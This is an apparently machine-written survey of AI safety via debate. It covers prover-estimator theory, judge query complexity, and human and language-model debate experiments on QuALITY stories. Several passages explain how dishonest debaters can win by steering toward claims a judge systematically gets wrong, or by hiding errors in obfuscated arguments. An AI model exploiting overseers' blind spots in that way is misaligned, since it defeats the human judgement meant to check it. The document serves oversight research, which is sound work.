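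In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a large change to a program to show how much extra work this requires. In a debate that narrows to one point, the reviewer might say that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The programmer traces the function and gets the right value. The reviewer replies that a library function it uses behaves differently, the programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer says that the company runs another version. The judge only has to look up the version number. Under doubly-efficient debate, the programmer would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

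### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol returns to narrowing, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. He only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
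3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the change. If it has moved the other way, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

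Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. Alice also receives a small initial reward that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims and the conclusion needs all of them. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then rejects the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides another error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice earns very little because she doesn't know where her argument fails either.

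Bob could use the same trick against an honest argument. If ten true subclaims are all essential, he can still say that one of them is false, and he is again off by only 10 points on each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose Bob's estimates make each subclaim wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, such estimates can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most

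$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

For the ten essential subclaims, *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Out of 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and the critic, Bob, would have to overturn about 10 of those to remove the majority. If he spreads doubt evenly, he has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. Small doubts about each study therefore have little effect on the conclusion.

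If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her an expected reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ after *d* rounds, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power than she has who keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

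where *η* is an allowance that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. This limit on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not her argument is stable. A true but unstable argument may lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as an error on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell it from a false one. For mathematics, where arguments do depend on every step, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and debating only the rest.

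Stability also affects how many debates training would need. If each claim has three subclaims and Bob challenges them at random, catching one hidden error takes on the order of 3¹⁰ (59,049) ten-round debates. Under the new protocol, it takes on the order of *ρ*¹⁰. If any two of three true subclaims are enough to support each claim, *ρ* is 1.5, which gives about 58 debates.

These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge's payoffs can reward honesty overall and still favour the wrong side in some debates. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 8 to the power *q* for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The proof also only shows that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the right answers at every step, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

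The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the three original authors on the July 2026 version.

### How much the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read the entire debate, which may be far too long for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little the judge can read and still decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the minimum total number of bits a judge must read from the transcript and the question's input to be sure of the right answer.

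Their main method makes Alice do the judge's work. She writes down the result of every elementary operation in the judge's own calculation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's reference, then the disputed result and its two inputs. They call this cross-examination, although it differs from Barnes and Christiano's rule, under which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent. If the calculation has *m* operations, the judge needs at most

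$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. That is about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debate can settle any PSPACE problem this way, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better. With 20 yes-or-no readings, each depending on the last, a judge can reach only about a million different places, so a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input needs about 20. Letting the judge choose places at random would save at most about three.

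Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size, and their formula gives a higher number when the judge's calculation is longer. The figure also leaves out the debaters' work, since Alice must write out every operation and both debaters again have unlimited computing power. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a person can check one logical operation at a glance but may need an afternoon to decide whether one step in an economic argument follows. The paper lists as an open problem whether debates between language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

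### Judges with blind spots

All these theorems rely on the judge to decide the last small question correctly. Suppose a judge of the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128. Alice claims 32, and at each split she puts the extra one in the half that contains 91. Her other counts are all true, so Bob has nothing else to challenge, and the debate reaches 91 after seven halvings. Alice wins every time, even though the judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers. If the judge instead erred at random in 1% of tests, this lie would succeed about 1% of the time.

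Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this weakness in a 2026 paper on judge hacking in recursive debate. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy on the claims a debater can steer towards. A judge's average accuracy can hide the problem completely, as it does with 91.

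They propose a jury as the remedy. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on the same analysis, Voudouris calls this only a partial remedy, because it works when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and can make matters worse when they share a bias. If each of three jurors independently has a 20% chance of thinking that 91 is prime, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three jurors and 73% with nine.

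When language models serve as a jury, their errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors were correlated within juries from a single family of models, on a scale where 1 means that the jurors always fail together. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation as high as Qwen3's, extra jurors add almost nothing. Juries that mixed different models still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

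### How to test the assumptions

Nobody can compute the best strategy for a debate in English, so experimenters can't check directly whether debaters play near-optimally. But they can look for a better strategy than the one training found by freezing a trained debater and training several new opponents against it. If one of them soon wins far more often than the old opponent did, the debaters were not near the equilibrium that the theorems describe. Failure to find such an opponent would be weaker evidence that they were near it, because the new opponents may have the same limitations as the old one. Kovařík and Carey proposed judging a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. By that standard, winning answers should be correct more often as the opponents get better at winning, which experimenters could also measure.

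To look for systematic error, experimenters could collect short claims with known answers, like those on which debates end, and put each to the same judges several times in different words. Mistakes that recur are the dangerous ones, and experimenters would need to let a debater search for more of them, since a random sample of numbers would probably miss 91, which people often mistake for a prime. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes another approach, adding rhetorical strategies to debates with known answers to see whether they give one side an advantage.

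The theorems about narrowing debates also assume that questions can be divided into parts the honest debater can answer. An experimenter could give the debater each subclaim on its own, without the rest of the debate, and combine the answers. If some answers are wrong, the debater couldn't defend its own argument. If all are right but the conclusion is still wrong, dividing the question left something out. This happened in OpenAI's book summaries, where every step was sound but the theme of the novel was lost. More capable debaters would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

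To test stability, experimenters could mark a few subclaims as false and ask the judge whether the conclusion still holds. Choosing the subclaims at random would make arguments look more stable than they are, because a dishonest estimator would look for the most damaging combination. The arguments in Ought's film-review experiment would have done badly on this test because they failed whenever one step failed. The value of *ρ* for a set of essential steps would therefore equal the number of steps in it. It would be useful to know how many of the arguments people rely on in science or policy are more robust.

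### A prover and an estimator in training

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with versions that had 3 and 8 billion parameters.

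The experiment used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories. Each debate began with the claim that a certain option was correct. The prover divided the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave a probability for each, and the prover chose one to divide further. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Each final claim was checked several times and decided by majority vote.

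Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each question. The estimator learned after every round from the judge models' verdicts on the subclaims. Its penalty was the Brier score,

$$(y - p)^2$$

where *p* is the estimated probability and *y* is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always says 50% scores 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Updating the estimator more often follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose proof has Bob adapt to a fixed Alice.

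Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou attributed the result to four of the theory's assumptions.

| Assumption | What Guan and Hou examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Brier score | Large swings, no consistent improvement |
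| Arguments divide in a stable way | Whether subclaims stayed relevant to the claim | Subclaims drifted off the point |
| Each debater responds well to the other | The prover's reward and its distance from the original model | Reward near zero or negative, almost no change in the model |
| The judge's verdicts are reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

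In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the estimator gave almost every subclaim about a 50% chance, even though it had access to the story. The first subclaim misrepresented the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first. As Guan and Hou argue, these problems probably reinforced each other. When a subclaim makes little sense, the judge models can't judge it reliably, so the estimator learns from a bad label.

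Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale, and conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. Their experiment doesn't establish that the failures are structural, because it repeated them only at three small model sizes, and they might not persist in models that can write a coherent argument. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and a lack of supervision over how the prover divided claims as limitations. The 8-billion-parameter model also took four days to complete 120 rounds, which limited how many other settings they could try.

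Guan and Hou's estimator had an easier task than the one in the theory, because it received a verdict on each subclaim it was trained on, while the protocol uses human judgement only in the last round. Its failure is therefore more likely to reflect weak models or noisy verdicts than the protocol's incentives. Guan and Hou described two other baselines, a model answering alone and an ordinary debate with a challenger, but they report comparisons only between trained and untrained models. Some of the untrained estimator's perfect scores were spurious because it had failed to give a valid probability.

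The experiment therefore never reached the problem that the protocol addresses. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation or build arguments with hidden flaws, and their debates were too shallow for a flaw to be hard to find. They propose to proceed in stages next time, starting with final claims that a program can verify. They would then collect coherent arguments without any training and train the estimator on those until it is well calibrated. After that, they would train both models together, and finally run tests with deliberately hidden flaws. With this order, each failure would point to one assumption.

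### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines one for AI systems that do AI research. The theorems about debate have a definite but limited role in that argument.

A post by the UK AI Security Institute lists what debate needs in order to reward the right behaviour: good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Continued training during use would then have to maintain that behaviour, which the post claims only for low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. The post uses prover-estimator debate as its example protocol, which partly addresses obfuscation. Experiments are needed to test the human input and the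 behaviour of trained models.

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. Because people can't judge every debate, a model has to imitate them, and the safety case needs limits on both how often people are systematically wrong and how often the model systematically departs from their judgments. If people are consistently wrong about 2% of final claims and the model departs from them on another 3%, the judge may be wrong about up to 5% of claims, which debaters could exploit. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low these figures would have to be. The example of 91 suggests that no fixed percentage is enough unless experimenters also know how easily a debater can reach the claims that the judge gets wrong.

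They expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but still expect cognitive biases and reasoning failures. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that Anthropic's research agenda also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and describes protocol changes that would only partly reduce it.

People may know some truths from experience with many examples, without any step-by-step argument for them, as with a physicist's sense that a problem is easier to treat in terms of energy. Debate would then be useful for fewer questions. Buhl and colleagues were more worried that there might be compelling step-by-step arguments for some false claims. They say that the cross-examination protocol avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate doesn't. To find out how common such arguments are, experimenters would need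 questions with known answers and debaters good enough to make the strongest case for a wrong answer.

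## Human debates on reading comprehension, 2022 and 2023

The physics debates needed debaters who understood something the judge did not. Researchers at New York University instead ran three experiments on reading comprehension, where a debater only needs to have read the story. People argued and judged answers to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. In two of the experiments, arguments for opposing answers did not help judges. In the third, judges of debates were right ten percentage points more often than judges who questioned a single adviser.

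### One argument on each side

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and included one to three short quotations from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 stories.

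The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, three for each question. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three kinds of wrong answer: those that had fooled hurried readers, those that careful readers had picked as the best decoy, and those that met both criteria.

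| What the judge could see | Wrong answer met both criteria | Fooled hurried readers only | Best decoy for careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Judges did best on every kind of question when they saw the quotations without any arguments. A lack of reading time doesn't seem to explain this. Judges who had the arguments typically answered after 57 of the 90 seconds, and in a pilot with other workers, it made almost no difference whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

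Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them out of mistrust. Neither group was more accurate. Judges who said they had read the quotations did better than those who hadn't. Each extra quotation made judges who saw the arguments about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, whether or not that answer was correct.

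Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. Nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading argument, so the judge had to find them. The researchers thought debate might need several turns, and did not take their result as strong evidence against debate in general.

### Adding a counter-argument

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation later the same year by having freelance writers reply to the arguments from the earlier experiment. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer was that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The wrong answer's defender quoted the ship's remark that its masters would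 be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The writer who replied said that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a kind of point that critics in Ought's film-review experiment had no way to make.

The researchers also chose better judges, keeping the 16 most accurate of the 32 freelancers they tried out. Judges had five minutes per judgment with the story open, and answered once after the opening material and again after the replies. A comparison condition showed the same quotations without the arguments. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile below 60% confidence at first and below 75% later.

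| What the judge could see | Abstaining pays below | Right / wrong after openings | Right / wrong after replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

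When judges had less incentive to abstain, those who saw arguments were wrong slightly more often, and the replies didn't help. When abstaining paid more, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant once Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions. The reported statistics imply that the test compared only 13 judges, so it could have missed a small benefit, although the estimates slightly favor judging without arguments.

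Poor writing is unlikely to explain why debate didn't help. The researchers reread all the arguments about four stories and scored them out of 10 by how close each came to the best case available. Replies supporting the correct answer averaged 7.9, and those supporting the wrong one averaged 7.1. About the same share clearly addressed the opposing argument, 90% on the correct side and 85% on the wrong side. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were partly a matter of interpretation, so both sides could make about equally convincing cases. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made the task especially hard for debate. They concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical questions.

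### Practised debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues took their questions from the same source but changed nearly everything else. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates on the university's debate team, six researchers on the project and one master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. The same people debated and judged, though nobody judged two questions about the same story. The study used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

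1. The judge, who can't see the story, states a probability for each of the two answers.
2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time. Each statement may have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge updates the probabilities and may ask questions, request a particular passage or explain what remains unclear.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and the judge decides after each round whether to continue.

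The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who is 90% sure gains by continuing if another round would raise that to about 92%. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The scores counted only towards a leaderboard, since everyone received an hourly wage.

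In the consultancies, the single adviser could write twice as much per turn as a debater could. Michael and colleagues ran both formats with either people or GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, making the arguments. The judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New characters quoted per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
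| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Human debates were also about a third shorter than human consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The judges' average of 84% fell short of the 90% that Barnes and Christiano wanted, although each judge in the better half of the group reached 90%.

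One pair of sessions, which the researchers selected as an illustration, shows how an opponent can help the judge. In a story called "The Cool War", the Russian spy Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he wanted to make trouble for the Americans or to use the Cubans as scapegoats, which was the correct answer. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance near the United States, and after the opening statements the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The honest debater then pointed out that this conversation came before the events that mattered, and quoted a later passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer.

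In the consultancy on the same question, the adviser defended the wrong answer with the same quotation. When the judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other side, the adviser mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with weapons, but not that they blamed a "fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge did not reach the correct answer.

The evidence for a difference between debate and consultancy is modest. The reported p-value is 0.04, based on about 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Allowing for differences between judges gives a p-value of 0.0487.

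The researchers also started running consultancies only in June 2023, four months after they started the debates. By the time they began regular feedback sessions, participants had a lot of experience with debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. This could have made consultancy look worse, although the debate figures also include the group's earliest attempts at debate.

### Why the advantage disappeared with GPT-4

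GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower than people on how well it engaged with the opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was even worse at lying. When it defended the wrong answer, it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the correct answer, less often than when it defended the wrong one. They had learned to ask it for a summary of the story or about the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. When it was honest, its replies to these questions didn't fully reassure the judge.

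Michael and colleagues found that when skilled students argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. They inferred that debate should become more useful as models get better at arguing and deceiving. But the gap between the formats changes by 12 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance could easily account for it. GPT-4 also differed from the students in honesty as well as skill, because its training had discouraged it from lying.

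### Why judges chose wrongly

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the likely causes, often more than one per session. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition. In 21%, the debaters did not properly answer each other.

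A quarter of the failed debates ended after the opening statements, before either side could reply. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Michael and colleagues proposed requiring an extra round in both situations. They had expected judges to continue until they were nearly certain, since the penalty for each round was only 0.05, but suspected that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing.

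Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, and the task gave them little opportunity to arise. Debaters could usually settle a question with a few passages, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story in the average debate. In the physics debates, a disputed claim could rest on dozens of further claims, with no text to check them against.

### What changed between the experiments

| Factor | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Human debates, 2023 |
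|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one reply | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly members of a university debate team |
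| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, chosen for accuracy | The same people as the debaters |
| Baseline | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | One adviser with an assigned answer |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72%, after replies | 84% |
| Accuracy at baseline | 72–74% | 75%, after replies | 74% |

The two-turn figures are from the condition with the weaker incentive to abstain, and they count abstentions as failures. The judges were doing different tasks, so the similarity between the baselines in the last row is a coincidence.

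The 2022 experiments used a different baseline from Michael and colleagues. They tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps a judge who otherwise depends on one unreliable adviser. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second, so the results may not conflict.

The 2023 experiment had no group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Its judges mostly started close to 50%, so 84% is a large improvement over guessing. But the quotations might account for much of that improvement, as they accounted for all of it in 2022. The amount of quotation can't explain why debate did better than consultancy, because consultants revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average. The choice of passages might explain it, since a dishonest consultant leaves out the ones that matter.

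An experiment with language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) comes closer to separating these effects. The judge, also a language model, read a case for each answer, each written without sight of the other. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing both sides rather than from rebuttal. This may not hold for the 2023 debates, because human debaters may rebut better than those models did.

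Randomly assigning answers also weakens consultancy. If human advisers with the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time and overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser had the correct answer. If an equally persuasive adviser chose the answer and was right on 90% of questions, judges would be right about 85% of the time, which is no worse than debate.

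Other experiments with human judges suggest that opposing arguments help mainly when the adviser is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let 192 people question GPT-4 about problems it got right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on the problems GPT-4 got wrong. Such problems are twice as common in a baseline where the adviser is wrong half the time.

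Measuring judges' accuracy before a debate as well as after it also changes the estimated size of the effect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after AI debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but debate raised judges' accuracy by only about seven points from where they started.

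**Access to the story.** Michael and colleagues suspected that judges in 2022 paid little attention to the arguments because they could search the story themselves. The survey supports this for some judges. Judges with the story open still had room to improve, since they were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 90% for careful readers of such questions. But no experiment hid the story from only some judges while keeping the debaters and rules the same, so the effect of hiding it is unknown.

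The two-turn experiment shows that a single reply makes little difference when judges can see the story. The 2023 debates were not much longer, but nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. Michael and colleagues thought this discouraged lies, because an opponent might always get another chance to expose them. They did not compare open-ended debates with fixed-length ones.

**Questions from the judge.** In pilots where judges couldn't ask questions, debaters repeated themselves, judges remained confused about basic points, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated the strength of their case. The researchers published no accuracy figures for these pilots. Questions can't by themselves explain the gap between debate and consultancy in 2023, since judges could ask them in both. Debate can also help without them. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants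 read finished debates between AI systems, with three turns per side, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though about half had started with a mistaken belief.

Only the GPT-4 sessions isolate the effect of debater skill, because they change the debaters and keep the other rules the same. Judges in those sessions could not see the story, could ask questions and could continue as long as they liked, yet debate did no better than consultancy. Those three features were therefore not enough to give debate an advantage. It is unknown whether the freelance writers of 2022 would have produced one under the same rules, or whether the debate team would have helped judges who could see the story.

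## Language models debating a text the judge cannot see

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue about stories hidden from human judges, who did no better with debate than with consultancy. A group at Anthropic and another led by Khan and colleagues soon got better results from language models on the same kind of question. The accuracies below come from 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

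### Anthropic's one-turn debates

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the earlier experiment. A version of Claude 2 read a QuALITY story and wrote one argument for each of two answers. A program checked the quotations against the story, and another version of Claude 2 judged without seeing the story. Neither side saw the other's argument, because models in Anthropic's previous attempts had ignored their opponents and become incoherent over several rounds.

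On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge was right 73.1% of the time at first and 77.7% after both debaters and judge had trained for 50 steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67% throughout, so it could often guess the answer. Debate added about 6 points at first and 11 after training. The debaters could not reply to each other, so this gain came from giving the judge a case for each answer.

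### The rules of the 2024 debates

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the HARD subset and kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. These questions were harder to guess. GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge, scored 48% without the story, about the same as chance.

1. Each debater receives the story and an answer to defend. Both get the same instructions, which don't reveal which answer is correct.
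2. The debaters make private notes, then write their arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each.
3. A program ignores punctuation and capital letters and looks for each quotation in the story. It marks exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified.
4. In the second round the debaters criticise each other's arguments, and in the third they defend their own.
5. The judge reads all three rounds and chooses an answer. Model judges read each debate twice, with the answers in a different order each time, because they tend to favour one position.

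In consultancy, the single adviser could write 300 words per round, so both formats had the same limit of 900 words.

With its first instructions, the GPT-4-Turbo judge believed quotations marked "unverified" as readily as those marked "verified". Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions and tested them on 150 questions by changing the marks on one side's genuine quotations to "unverified". The judge's accuracy was now high when the wrong side's quotations were marked "unverified" and low when the correct side's were.

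The debaters also had trouble lying. Their original training had encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, even when told not to. Irving and Askell had warned that debate looks better than it is when debaters lie badly, so Khan and colleagues adjusted the debaters' instructions to raise their win rate rather than the judge's accuracy. Using the most tempting wrong answer also helped, since a long story usually contains some quotations that seem to support it.

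### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues improved the debaters in two ways without changing the models' weights. In best-of-N, a debater writes N versions of its argument. A second model, which, like the judge, can't see the story, reads each version beside a stock reply that merely insists on the other answer. The debater then uses the version that makes the second model most confident in the debater's answer.

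In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of the debater's draft. Another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This raised persuasiveness less than best-of-N did, perhaps because writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

The researchers made 20 debaters from four models by varying these methods, and each played four opponents on 291 questions, arguing both sides. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

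$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Debaters were rated relative to an unimproved Claude 2.1, whose rating was set at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 across three model judges, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

The main comparison used this version of GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and consultant.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
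|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's score without help and its score with the story. Consultancy closed about 13%.

The 21 human judges came from a group of 30. Khan and colleagues chose them without using an answer key, selecting those who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. The judges made 953 judgements on only 47 questions, so the sample is less varied than it may appear from the total. The 60% figure for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice.

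People judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not change their accuracy in debate, and it lowered the accuracy of model judges. Michael and colleagues had thought questions were important after pilots without questions went badly, but these debates worked without them.

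People were also better than models at knowing when they might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the finished debates they read, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Model judges were consistently overconfident. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo removed about a fifth of its errors in debate but none in consultancy, presumably because a misleading consultant tends to fool the judge the same way every time.

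Best-of-16 may not explain the contrast with Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates. Khan and colleagues had also run several smaller experiments with people, the first of which used GPT-4 without best-of-N or critiques. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that compared the two, and people judged 86% to 92% of finished debates correctly. The instructions to attack in one round and defend in the next may have helped, and the fixed length may have too, since Michael and colleagues' judges could stop after the opening statements.

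### Why persuasion helped in debate but not in consultancy

Khan and colleagues' most important result is that the judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive model debated each other, whereas more persuasive advisers in consultancy made the judge less accurate.

To see why, Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers, *E*ᶜ, and another for defending wrong ones, *E*ᴵ. In a debate between two copies, the judge's expected accuracy is

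$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}$$

If a debater gains 100 points on both ratings, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods. A 200-point advantage for the truth gives 76% accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with their overall rating.

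Consultancy works differently. If the judge accepts a share *c* of correct advice and a share *w* of wrong advice, and half of the advice is wrong, accuracy is

$$\frac{c+(1-w)}{2}$$

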